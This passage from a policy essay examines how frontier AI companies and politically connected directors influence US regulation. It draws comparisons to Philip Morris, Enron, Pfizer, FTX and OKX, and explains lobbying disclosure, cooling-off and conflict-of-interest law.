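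SB 53 both supports and complicates this argument. The law, which Anthropic supported, turned voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. But it prescribes no particular safety standard and leaves developers to define the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous.

Some weak rules may be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to model a company that creates a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, possibly because the creator does less safety work when the law requires the specialists to do it. Appropriate standards for both parties improve safety and performance, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

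This is only a model, but it gives legislators a reason to be suspicious if a frontier developer proposes regulating the uses of AI and not its developers. It also shows how rules that bind a company could benefit it without harming anyone, by making its promises more credible.

### What AI policy experts told researchers

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out how AI companies influence US policy. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, including some in Europe. They did not approach anyone who was working at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

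Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews covered using regulation against competitors, the main subject of the public argument between Sacks and Anthropic. Most experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. A company sets the agenda when it persuades officials which risks matter or which kind of rule to consider. It might publish its own safety policy and present it as a model for legislation, or emphasise competition with China as a reason not to regulate. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10.

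Nine interviews covered companies' control of information, and seven covered officials' respect for technical expertise or fame. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know far more than legislators do. One think tank economist described an executive whose many friendships gave the company a greater voice in policy debates. A politically connected director might help a company in a similar way, but Wei and colleagues did not study boards.

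Some experts did not consider the revolving door a major problem in AI policy at the time, while others expected it to become one once there were rules to enforce. One of them thought companies would especially want to hire the officials who had written the first AI rules.

The interviews predate SB 53 and the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue. One expert doubted that developers wanted to use regulation against competitors, since the developers had not yet succeeded in selling their products. That reason no longer applies to Anthropic. The counts also reflect what a small group of outsiders considered important, which may differ from what changed officials' minds.

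*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a more recent paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examines how the industry interferes with regulation. The most common arguments they found were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. They also found former policymakers advising or working for major AI companies. These findings fit the fear of weak rules better than Sacks's claim that developers want strict ones.

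In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments to US agencies about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained more evidence. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture, but they could not study private calls and meetings, where a well-connected director would be most useful.

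*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why private advice could still matter. Legislators who know they don't understand a fast-changing technology ask the people who do, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Officials may be especially likely to ask a director who once worked in government, because they already trust him or her. Accurate advice could still omit options the company dislikes.

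### How to test a company's support for regulation

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can check whether it supports rules that bind it more than its rivals. Anthropic's support for SB 53 partly meets this test, because the law places heavier duties on Anthropic than on start-ups but treats OpenAI and Google the same as Anthropic. Support for a rule that restricted a company more than competitors of its own size would be stronger evidence of public-interest motives.

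OpenAI's August 2026 request that California require monitoring during training and evaluation is weaker evidence. Three days earlier, Kahn had reported that OpenAI was introducing more comprehensive monitoring at those stages. OpenAI was therefore asking the state to require something the company had already begun to do, much as the former congressional staffer had described. The rule could still be good, but the request does not show that OpenAI would accept a rule it found inconvenient.

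A company's support for regulation is also more convincing if it continues when it could hurt the company's interests. Amodei defended SB 53 in 2025, a week after Sacks attacked Anthropic. He softened the defence by praising the president's AI Action Plan and listing areas of agreement with the administration, but he did not withdraw his support for the law. In September 2026 he called for regulation again, although Anthropic had only recently repaired its relations with the Commerce Department.

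OpenAI's record is less consistent. It withheld its endorsement while SB 53 was under debate, and The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats. A company can change its mind for good reasons, but OpenAI's new position would be more convincing if the company held it when a bill threatened its profits and the vote was uncertain. Its late endorsement of California's two audit bills did not meet that standard.

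Support for outside enforcement may be the hardest of these tests to fake. A company that only wants to look responsible can easily publish a safety plan, but it takes a real risk if it lets an independent auditor check the plan and a regulator punish it for breaking its promises. OpenAI's support for SB 315, which makes verification compulsory, counts in its favour. Amodei told KQED that SB 53 could go further. Anthropic could make that remark more credible by asking California to restore the audit requirement and the $10 million maximum penalty.

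Any of these tests can give the wrong answer about a single bill, because a sincere company may oppose a badly written audit rule and an insincere one can endorse a strict bill that has no chance of passing. Comparing a company's positions on several bills, including the amendments it requests, is therefore better. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company would fail this test if its director praised compulsory audits in a speech and then asked a senator to make them voluntary, but the public might never learn of the request.

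## Examples from tobacco, energy trading, pharmaceuticals and cryptocurrency

Private dealings between companies and officials sometimes become public, usually years later and because of a lawsuit, a bankruptcy or a change of owner. The best-known cases from other industries rely on records that came out this way. These cases are a skewed sample, because people rarely write about well-connected directors who cause no controversy. They show what can happen when a politically connected company wants something from government, but not how often.

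### Philip Morris and the Tobacco Control Act

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four competitors sued. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for the companies, holding that Congress had never meant to give the agency that power. Shortly afterward, Philip Morris announced that it now wanted some form of tobacco regulation.

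McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, investigated this change using about 3,000 internal documents, which became public under a 1998 settlement between the tobacco industry and 46 states. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, who ran corporate affairs, told Philip Morris's board that regulation was part of a plan to make people see the company as a normal, legitimate business. The company also thought regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from a Republican Congress than from a later Democratic one. Its polling that month suggested the plan could work. Half of adults had an unfavourable view of the company, but this fell to 35% when they knew it supported FDA regulation.

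Philip Morris gave the public a different explanation. It tested several explanations on 12 focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones. The company then settled on a message about stability, predictability and informed adult choice. It may have been sincere, but its message left out the company's image problem.

Philip Morris had its lawyers draft model legislation, and it gave members of Congress wording for their bills. In March 2001 it published a white paper on the regulation it favoured, but the paper omitted one of its main demands, which was to keep a preemption clause in a 1965 law on cigarette labels. The company wanted to keep the clause because courts had interpreted it as blocking some lawsuits against tobacco companies under state law. When the staff of Senator Bill Frist, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a bill that would have repealed the clause,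 the company's chief lobbyist told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

Philip Morris came to prefer Frist's bill and a narrower one from Representative Tom Davis, a Virginia Republican, but it tried to hide this. Parrish told the *Washington Post* in June 2001 that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill and did not support it. Yet the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, an op-ed and a letter seeking co-sponsors for Davis to use. Opposition from other tobacco companies also helped hide Philip Morris's preference. One of its lawyers told a member of the House that this opposition would stop people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco".

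Executives, lawyers, lobbyists and consultants did all of this, and a politically connected director isn't needed to explain any of it. In one three-month period, the company's field teams met representatives of 650 organisations, such as chambers of commerce and retail associations, and about a fifth of them supported its position.

The parent company, by then called Altria, later had such a director. Altria's *Our Board of Directors* lists Gerald Baliles, a former governor of Virginia, as a member since 2008. Altria's *Stockholder Meeting Notice* (2009) recommended re-electing him that May, a few weeks before the tobacco bill passed. But Philip Morris had started asking for regulation eight years before he joined, and it would be unfair to assume that he lobbied for the bill just because he was on the board when it passed.

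The Davis and Frist bills failed. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a stronger bill, the first that both the company and several leading health groups supported. That bill also failed, and McDaniel and Malone suspected that the company had known it would. The company's continued support for the legislation makes this less likely. Both sides still supported it when lawmakers reintroduced it in 2007, according to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, an analysis for Congress (Redhead and Burrows, 2007). Philip Morris still largely supported it in June 2009, when Congress passed the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*.

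The final law differed a good deal from what the company had wanted in 2001. The table compares the aims McDaniel and Malone found in the company's papers with the law as described in *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) and CBS News' *Tobacco Bill's Big Winner*.

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | The 2009 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State rules | Keep the 1965 preemption clause | States can regulate tobacco marketing and sales, but federal law overrides their product standards |
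| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Large graphic warnings on the front and back |
| Nicotine | No FDA power to eliminate it | The FDA can reduce nicotine, but not to zero |
| Words such as "light" | Keep them | Likely to disappear from packs |
| Advertising | Restrict only what children see | The FDA can restrict advertising and promotion more generally |

Philip Morris got what it wanted on nicotine and part of what it wanted on state rules, but lost on most other points. It supported the law anyway, probably because the law still helped its reputation and market position. According to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, Altria lawyer Mark Berlind said openly that supporting such legislation would strengthen Philip Morris's reputation as the "most responsible" cigarette maker.

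Competitors thought Philip Morris supported the bill to protect its market position. Lorillard, the third-largest manufacturer, called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. Philip Morris had 50.4% of the US market in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. Limits on advertising do less harm to a brand that smokers already know. The law also exempts products on sale by February 15, 2007 from needing FDA approval, so established cigarettes could stay on the market while many new ones had to wait for approval.

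The competitors had their own profits to protect, but their argument has some force. Glantz and colleagues, public health critics of the industry, similarly wrote that even a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company led the market. The law could still save lives while benefiting the company.

The graphic warnings, one of the law's main protections, took far longer than Congress had intended. The FDA proposed a set in 2011, cigarette companies sued, and a federal appeals court struck the warnings down in 2012. The agency finished a new rule in 2020. Further lawsuits had postponed it again by December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. Smokers were still not seeing the warnings more than 13 years after the law passed. A frontier safety law could face similar delays if it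 leaves important details to an agency and developers challenge that agency in court.

### Wendy Gramm and Enron

On November 16, 1992, less than two weeks after Bill Clinton was elected president, the Texas company Enron and several other energy companies petitioned the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to stop overseeing energy derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on the price of a commodity such as natural gas.

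Wendy Gramm, who chaired the commission, began a rapid review of the petition. She resigned in January 1993 and joined Enron's board five weeks later. In April the commission issued a final order granting the exemption. The order also exempted the contracts from the agency's general anti-fraud authority.

Gramm started the process that led to the exemption, but the final order came about three months after she left, so the remaining commissioners share responsibility for it. Some accounts leave out this delay. The Nation's *Enron's Enablers*, for example, states that Gramm granted the exemption and resigned six days later.

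Enron gave Gramm a board seat within months of her handling a petition from the company, which raises the suspicion that the seat was a reward. The timing does not prove that anyone promised her a job. Other companies had signed the same petition, and Enron was also winning concessions from agencies that she did not run. In 1993, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, exempted Enron from parts of a law that restricted utilities' investments, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation.

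In 2000 Enron lobbied Congress to write a similar exemption into law. LittleSis' *Celebrating ten years of derivatives deregulation* (2010) quotes an email from Enron lobbyist Chris Long to his superiors about a meeting on the bill. Long had asked for a full exclusion for all non-agricultural commodities and had learned that the Treasury would not oppose favourable wording on energy. LittleSis adds that Enron then spent months planning how to influence Senator Phil Gramm, Wendy Gramm's husband. Congress passed the law that December. His wife's seat on Enron's board gave the senator a clear conflict of interest, and The Nation describes Enron as the biggest contributor to his campaigns. But Enron's months of planning suggest that her seat did not guarantee his help, and Long's email is evidence of a lobbyist's work, not hers.

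The petition and Gramm's board seat were public at the time, but the emails came out only after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. That month, *Blind Faith*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Slocum, 2001), called for an investigation of Gramm's husband and the White House.

The best-documented criticism of Wendy Gramm as a director concerns oversight rather than lobbying. She sat on Enron's audit committee, which was supposed to check the company's accounts. A congressional report found that the board "knowingly allowed Enron to engage in high-risk accounting", according to Time's *Enron's Board Games*. Liddell has a similar responsibility on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. A failure by such a committee at an AI company could do much more damage than anything its members did in Washington.

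### Scott Gottlieb and Pfizer

Scott Gottlieb ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019. In June 2019, within three months of leaving, he joined the board of Pfizer, a drug company the FDA regulates. Pfizer put him on its science and technology committee and its regulatory and compliance committee.

The appointment quickly drew criticism. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Pfizer's chief executive to ask what the company was paying Gottlieb and whether he would stand aside from any board decisions (Senator Warren's office, 2019). She also requested the company's emails about his recruitment. The same questions would apply to almost any former regulator who joins the board of a company they used to oversee.

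The best-known episode came in August 2021, when Pfizer was selling a COVID-19 vaccine, and concerned a Twitter post rather than a rule that Pfizer wanted from the government. Brett Giroir, another former head of the FDA, wrote on Twitter that immunity from infection was superior to immunity from vaccination, and that there was no scientific justification for demanding proof of vaccination from people who had already had the disease. According to Fox News, Gottlieb emailed Todd O'Boyle, a senior policy manager at Twitter, and called the post "corrosive".

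Gottlieb objected in the email on scientific grounds, complaining that Giroir had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a single study, according to NTD's *Pfizer board member responds after emails show he pressured Twitter to censor*. Twitter then labelled the post misleading, according to a thread by the writer Alex Berenson that the blogger unga reproduced in *Twitter Files Release XX*. Berenson is a long-standing critic of the vaccines. This does not show that Gottlieb caused the label, since Twitter's staff might have reached the same decision on their own.

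Berenson published the email in January 2023, about 17 months after Gottlieb sent it. He could do so only because Elon Musk had bought Twitter and was giving selected writers access to its internal files. Gottlieb replied that he had raised concerns about posts he believed were "purposely false and inflammatory".

It is unclear in what capacity Gottlieb was acting. He was a doctor and former FDA commissioner with good reasons to care about public health claims, but he also had a duty as a director to Pfizer, which might sell fewer vaccines if employers and governments accepted past infection in place of vaccination. He could have believed everything he wrote in the email and still have helped Pfizer by writing it. There is no public evidence that Pfizer asked him to send it.

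Lobbying law did not cover the email, because O'Boyle worked for a private company, not the government. An AI company's director could send a similar email without registering or reporting it. For example, if a widely shared post claimed that a safety bill would ban open-source software, a director who supports the bill could email an acquaintance at the social media company and ask for a correction. If the post were false, the correction might help the public, but users who saw the label would not know that someone with a stake in the bill had asked for it.

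### FTX and its former regulators

In 2022 FTX, then one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, publicly supported the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a federal bill to regulate its own industry. The bill would have given the CFTC authority over trading in crypto tokens that are not securities, such as Bitcoin. No federal regulator had that authority at the time.

In September 2022, FTX US Derivatives, an FTX subsidiary that the CFTC regulated, announced that former CFTC commissioner Jill Sommers had joined its board, according to Markets Media's *Ex-CFTC Commissioner Sommers Joins FTX US Derivatives Board* (2022). Sommers said in the announcement that FTX was on its way to becoming the "most regulated" digital asset exchange in the world, according to The Block's *FTX US Derivatives adds former CFTC commissioner to board*.

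Mark Wetjen, another former commissioner, had a more active role. Blockworks reported that FTX hired him as an executive to lead its communications with the CFTC, the SEC and congressional committees, and that he kept his seat on the subsidiary's board. He was already a director of that business, then called LedgerX, before FTX bought it, according to GARP's *Former financial regulators dive deeper into crypto*.

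The Block reported that FTX had also pressed the same agency, the CFTC, for more freedom in the products it could offer. A company can, without contradiction, want a regulator to have more authority and to approve its business model, but outsiders should look closely at the details of both requests when a company makes them together.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, about ten weeks after the Sommers announcement. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had diverted billions of dollars of customers' money to his own trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The derivatives subsidiary stayed out of the bankruptcy. Nothing in the announcements about Sommers and Wetjen suggests that either knew of the fraud, and it would be wrong to infer that they did from their seats on a different company's board.

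The bill never became law, but its supporters still thought it was needed. *Why Congress Needs to Act*, the record of a Senate Agriculture Committee hearing held after the collapse, notes that the White House had also urged Congress to close the gap. The supporters had a point, because if exchanges need rules to stop them from misusing customers' deposits, they still need those rules after one of the bill's supporters is found to have misused deposits.

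FTX was open about most of its political activity, including its connections and its position on the bill, but it hid what it was doing with customers' money. Lobbying disclosures would not have exposed the fraud, though an independent check of customers' accounts might have. Similarly, an AI developer's campaign for safety rules does not show whether its models are safe, so outsiders need some way to examine them.

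### Andrew Cuomo and OKX

The closest recent counterpart is Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic former governor of New York, who joined the board of the crypto exchange OKX on July 20, 2026. He had advised the company on its US regulatory strategy since 2023, according to *Cuomo Takes OKX Board Seat Before DOJ Oversight Ends* (2026). A month before joining the board, he became co-chair of a joint venture between OKX and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange (Weiss, 2026, *Former New York governor Andrew Cuomo to co-chair joint venture*).

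OKX clearly needs help with regulators. It pleaded guilty in early 2025 to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business and incurred more than $500 million in federal penalties. The Justice Department requires it to accept compliance oversight until February 2027. It also lacks a BitLicense, the permit for crypto businesses that New York introduced when Cuomo was governor, according to Protos' *OKX hires the architect of the BitLicense it never won*.

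Protos, a news site often critical of the cryptocurrency industry, speculates that Cuomo's appointment might help OKX get a licence from New York's financial regulator. But Cuomo had been out of office for almost five years, and his connections at the regulator may be weaker than they look because officials who owed their jobs to him have had time to leave. One of them, Linda Lacewell, ran the regulator while he was governor. She became OKX's chief legal officer in 2025, after Cuomo had reportedly urged the exchange to give her a board seat.

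Cuomo has publicly promoted OKX's business. On the day he joined its board, he appeared on Fox Business to argue for trading stocks around the clock as digital tokens, according to The Block's *Former NY Governor Cuomo joins OKX board, touts 24/7 tokenized trading* (2026). Anyone watching could learn of his connection to OKX and judge the argument accordingly. OKX has not disclosed what it pays him.

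The joint venture still needs regulatory approvals before it can operate as planned. Hell Gate's *Andrew Cuomo Is Spreading the Blockchain Gospel for a Massive Crypto Exchange* (2026) points out that Cuomo's role could raise serious ethical concerns if the venture seeks approval from New York's regulators. Those concerns would be much less serious if he recused himself from the application than if he phoned a former subordinate about it.

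### How AI companies compare

The five cases differ in whether the company wanted stricter rules, whether a connected director acted personally, and how much the public knew at the time.

| Company | Did it want stricter rules? | Did a connected director act personally? | What did the public know at the time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philip Morris | Yes, within limits | Not needed to explain the campaign, which staff and consultants ran | Its general support, but not its efforts for particular bills |
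| Enron | No, it wanted looser ones | Gramm acted as a regulator before she joined the board | The petition and her seat, but not the lobbying emails |
| Pfizer | No rule was at stake | Yes, Gottlieb emailed Twitter | His seat, but not the email |
| FTX | Yes, in the bill it supported | Yes, government relations were part of Wetjen's job | The former regulators' roles, but not the fraud |
| OKX | It mainly needs approvals | Yes, Cuomo promoted its plans on television | His seat and public statements, but not his pay |

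Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly supported rules that would bind them, and in this respect they resemble Philip Morris and FTX more than Enron. The tobacco case suggests that preemption and legal liability deserve the closest scrutiny, because Philip Morris publicized those terms least even though it cared about them most. OpenAI has openly backed limits on liability but has been less clear about preemption.

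SB 53 is less useful to the market leader than the tobacco law was, because it exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties and requires no approval for new models. The tobacco law would be a closer parallel if Congress let companies keep selling existing AI models but required them to get approval for new ones. Companies already selling good models would then have an advantage like Marlboro's, even if the rule had a sound safety purpose.

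The resemblance is weakest in the personal actions of connected directors. There is no public evidence that Liddell has contacted officials for Anthropic, as Wetjen's job required him to do for FTX, or that he has privately pressed another company, as Gottlieb did. The AI company directors known to talk to officials are chief executives, who would do so even without a board seat.

AI companies have also kept government relations more separate from the board than FTX did. Cuéllar left Anthropic's Trust and Powell McCormick left Meta's board before moving into management. At FTX, Wetjen held both roles at once, so he helped supervise a business while representing it to its regulator.

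Cuéllar and Gramm both did public work that affected a company they later joined. Gramm's commission was considering a petition from Enron itself for looser rules. She joined Enron while the petition was still pending, and the commission later granted it. Cuéllar's working group, by contrast, informed a law that gave Anthropic new duties, and he joined the Trust after that law had passed.

AI companies announce their board appointments, as all the companies in the table did, but the announcements don't show what directors say to officials in private. The public learned about Philip Morris's strategy because of a legal settlement, and about Gottlieb's email because Twitter was sold. No comparable release of documents has shown what politically connected directors do for AI companies, so the lack of evidence that they have lobbied is only weak evidence that they haven't.

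## What the law counts as lobbying, and what must be disclosed

Even if every company obeyed the law, public records would often not show which directors had spoken to officials. A company that lobbies the US federal government must report roughly what it spends, including the cost of a paid director's lobbying. But it must name the director only if lobbying takes up enough of the time he or she spends working for the company.

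### Which conversations are lobbying contacts

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes companies and lobbying firms register and file reports, which Congress publishes online. It does not limit what anyone may say to an official.

The U.S. Code defines a lobbying contact as an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official on behalf of a client. The communication must concern federal legislation, a federal rule or policy, the running of a federal programme, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. A company whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client.

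In Congress, the covered officials are the members and almost everyone who works for them or for a committee. In the executive branch, they include the president, the vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, generals and admirals, and people in top posts such as cabinet secretary. Political appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs also count.

Most career civil servants are not covered officials under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. According to the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), even senior career managers fall outside the Act unless they belong to one of the listed categories. This matters for AI because career specialists may do much of the technical work of evaluating models. A director who phoned the Commerce Secretary to ask for a change to an audit rule would be making a lobbying contact, but she would not be if she made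 the same request to a career scientist who was drafting the rule.

The Act also lists 19 exceptions, including speeches, published articles, testimony to a congressional committee and formal comments on a proposed rule. A request for a meeting is also exempt, as long as it includes no attempt to influence the official.

Written answers to an official's request for specific information are exempt too. If a Senate aide asks how long the company's engineers need to investigate an incident, the director can email the answer without making a lobbying contact, though giving the same answer over the phone might count as one.

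### When a director becomes a lobbyist

Under the Act, a lobbyist is someone who meets three conditions:

1. A client pays the person for services.
2. Those services include more than one lobbying contact.
3. Lobbying activities take up at least 20% of the time the person spends on services for that client over a three-month period.

Lobbying activities include lobbying contacts and any research, planning or other work meant to support them. The two contacts can fall in different quarters.

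The Act's definition of "employee" includes directors but excludes volunteers who receive no compensation. A director can therefore be a lobbyist only if the company compensates her, whether in fees, shares or some other way.

Part-time directors reach the 20% mark after fewer hours of lobbying than full-time executives. A director who works 40 hours a quarter for the company reaches it after eight hours of lobbying. A chief executive who works 520 hours a quarter (40 hours a week for 13 weeks) can lobby for just under 104 hours without becoming a lobbyist under the Act.

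A company can also divide the work so that nobody counts as a lobbyist. The guidance describes a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends 15% of her time on lobbying, while the other spends 25% of his time on it but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client. A small AI company could split the work between a director and an employee in the same way. Large developers gain less from this because they already employ lobbyists and have to register.

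The requirement that a contact be "on behalf of a client" leaves another gap. A director might tell a senator that she is only giving her own opinion. This would be hard to believe if she had just agreed on an amendment's wording with the company's policy staff, but an outsider would not know about that conversation.

### Naming a director and counting the cost

A company with in-house lobbyists must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For a lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a particular client. Both figures took effect in January 2025 and will next change on January 1, 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. A frontier developer with even one full-time lobbyist would probably spend more than $16,000 a quarter on that salary alone.

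Once a company has registered, its quarterly total must include all its lobbying costs, even those for employees who are not lobbyists. In one of the guidance's examples, the chief executive of a defence contractor flies to Washington to discuss renewing a contract. He spends less than 20% of his time on lobbying, so the company does not list him as a lobbyist. It still has to count the plane ticket, part of his salary and the cost of the time a research assistant spent writing his talking points. The same should apply to a paid director's fees, since the Act treats her as an employee.

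If a company pays a director $80,000 a quarter for 40 hours of work, and she spends six of those hours on lobbying, $12,000 of her pay counts as a lobbying cost. If the company spent $988,000 on its other lobbying, the total is $1 million. Companies round to the nearest $10,000, so her work raises the published figure from $990,000 to $1,000,000. Readers of the report could not tell whether the extra money paid for a director, a consultant or travel.

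If the director qualifies as a lobbyist, the company must disclose her name and any covered government post she has held in the previous 20 years. She must also file her own report twice a year on certain political contributions.

The company has to list the bills and specific issues it lobbied on, along with the chambers of Congress and the agencies it contacted. Even if its report names the board member, it does not have to name the officials contacted or say whether the company supported the bill, so a developer that asked for stronger audits could file almost the same report as one that asked Congress to remove them.

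The reports can also come months after the lobbying they cover. If a director becomes a lobbyist in early October, a company that has already registered would normally name her in the report due on January 20, and Congress may have voted by then. A covered official can find out sooner by asking. Anyone lobbying the official in person or by phone must then say whether they are registered and who their client is.

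Two developers that did the same work could report different spending totals, because companies may choose to calculate them using definitions from tax law. Those definitions cover fewer executive branch officials but include lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public.

The US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the Act. A person who knowingly breaks it can face a civil fine of up to $200,000, and one who does so "knowingly and corruptly" can go to prison for up to five years.

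### The seven acts of the invented director

The table applies the Act to the hypothetical director who worked to get a safety bill passed. Some of its answers are only probable, because the Clerk's guidance does not have the force of law.

| What she did | Is it a lobbying contact? | Is it supporting work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapped the committee | No, she spoke only to company staff | Yes, staff will use the map when they contact senators |
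| Edited the position paper | No | Yes, if the company meant to give the paper to officials |
| Introduced the chief executive to a White House colleague | Not if she only asked for a meeting | Yes, it led to a lobbying contact by the chief executive |
| Phoned a senator's chief of staff twice | Yes, probably two contacts | Preparing for the calls also counts |
| Wrote an op-ed | No, published articles are exempt | Usually not, unless she wrote it for use in private contacts |
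| Recommended a former aide for a post | Only if the post needs Senate confirmation and she acted for the company | Usually not |
| Voted to fund a campaign group | No | No, though campaign finance law may require disclosure |

It is hard to say whether the introduction counts as lobbying. The guidance describes a former congressional chief of staff who now lobbies for a client and phones her old boss, ostensibly to check on a bill. It concludes that the client presumably expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the member. An official could apply the same reasoning to a director who phones a former White House colleague, even if she only asks for a meeting.

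In her first call to the senator's office, the director asked only what the senator would need to support the bill. Routine factual questions are exempt, but she was negotiating for a vote, so the exemption probably does not apply. Her second call, in which she confirmed that the company accepted the amendment, was clearly a lobbying contact. Under the guidance, conversations with the same official on different days are presumed to be separate contacts, so she has probably made more than one lobbying contact.

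Whether her recommendation of the former aide counts as a lobbying contact depends on the job. The under secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act would presumably need Senate confirmation, so recommending the aide for that post on the company's behalf would count, but recommending the aide for a staff job in the under secretary's office would not.

She spent six of her 40 hours, or 15%, on lobbying. This is below the 20% threshold, so she is not a lobbyist, and the company must count the cost of her work but does not have to name her. If she had spent ten hours, or 25%, on lobbying, she would be a lobbyist, and the company would have to name her and disclose her White House job.

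The result is the same if the four extra hours come on top of her other work. She would then have spent ten hours out of 44, or about 23%.

But only hours that meet the Act's definition count. If three of the ten hours went into the op-ed, the company could reasonably put her lobbying at seven hours out of 40, or 17.5%, and leave her name out. The company makes this calculation itself, from records the public does not see.

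### Cooling-off rules for former officials

A separate criminal law, section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, limits what people can do after they leave government. It mostly bans them from contacting certain officials on someone else's behalf to influence a decision. It generally allows them to give advice behind the scenes, with exceptions such as a one-year limit on using confidential information about trade and treaty negotiations. A former official could usually tell a company who has influence on a committee, or edit its position paper, the day after leaving.

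The main cooling-off periods depend on the person's old job.

| Former job | Length | Whom they may not lobby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior executive branch official | One year | Their former department or agency |
| Vice president, cabinet secretary or top White House aide | Two years | Their former agency, and holders of top posts anywhere in the executive branch |
| Senator | Two years | Both chambers of Congress |
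| Member of the House | One year | Both chambers of Congress |
| Highly paid Senate employee | One year | The whole Senate |
| Highly paid aide to a House member | One year | That member and the member's staff |

The one-year ban for senior executive branch officials applies "in connection with any matter", according to NIH's *One-Year Cooling Off Period for Senior Employees*, so it covers general legislation as well as contracts and licences. But it only restricts contact with an official's former department or agency. Neither this ban nor the two-year ban for the most senior executive officials stops them from contacting Congress.

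The invented director left the White House 14 months ago, and she could legally have phoned the senator's chief of staff on her first day out of office. Introducing the chief executive to the director's former White House colleague is riskier. The one-year ban would have expired by now, but if she was a top aide, she is banned for another ten months, and contacting the colleague to win the administration's support for the bill could be a crime.

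Former members of Congress face the opposite limits. Will Hurd could not have lobbied Congress for OpenAI until January 2022, a year after he left the House, but this rule would not have stopped him from lobbying the White House.

Section 207 also permanently bars anyone who worked in the executive branch from representing someone else before a federal agency or court on a particular matter that involved specific parties, if they participated in it "personally and substantially" while in government. For example, a Commerce Department official who helped decide whether to lift the export restrictions on Anthropic's models could not later represent Anthropic in the same matter. A two-year ban covers matters that were merely under the official's responsibility during their last year in the job.

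The lifetime ban usually does not cover general legislation, because such legislation has no specific parties. The Department of the Interior's *DEO Decision Trees 207a1 and 207a2* says that the ban does not cover legislation or rulemaking of general applicability. An official could therefore help write an audit rule for all frontier developers, wait out any cooling-off period, and then lobby the same agency about that rule for one of those developers. If the agency used the rule to suspend a particular company's model while the official worked at the agency, that decision would involve a specific party, and the lifetime ban could apply.

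Liddell's White House job ended with Trump's first term in January 2021, so any one- or two-year ban had expired long before he joined Anthropic's board. The one-year ban for generals still applied to Nakasone when he joined OpenAI's board. A 2017 defence law also bars retired four-star officers from lobbying the Defense Department for two years. Neither rule would have stopped Nakasone from advising OpenAI on how to protect its models.

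### Advising the government while serving on a board

Cooling-off rules do not address people who hold a board seat and a government advisory role at the same time. Paul Christiano, for example, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board while advising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The main law on such conflicts is section 208 of title 18. It bars government employees from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. If an employee is a director of an organisation, the law treats its financial interests as the employee's own. The law also covers temporary advisers whom the government appoints as "special government employees", even if unpaid. It does not normally cover independent contractors, so Christiano's obligations depend on the terms of his advisory role.

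If Christiano is a special government employee, he would have to recuse himself from the centre's tests of a new OpenAI model, even if he owned no shares. A bad result could delay the model's release and reduce the value of the Foundation's stake in the company. He might also have to recuse himself from tests of a close competitor's model, because OpenAI could gain customers if that model were delayed.

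Section 208 covers more than the lifetime ban in section 207, because a "particular matter" under section 208 need not involve specific parties and can include a rule aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies. Advice on a testing standard for the few developers that train frontier models could therefore require recusal, but advice on how the government should fund AI research in general probably would not. This could explain why Christiano announced that he would recuse himself from only some matters.

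Recusal limits Christiano's government work, but it does not stop him from voting as a director. Federal ethics rules also bar government employees from using confidential information for private gain. If he learned how the centre planned to test for a dangerous capability, he could not tell OpenAI. He might have to leave a Foundation board meeting if the other directors discussed how the company should prepare for the test.

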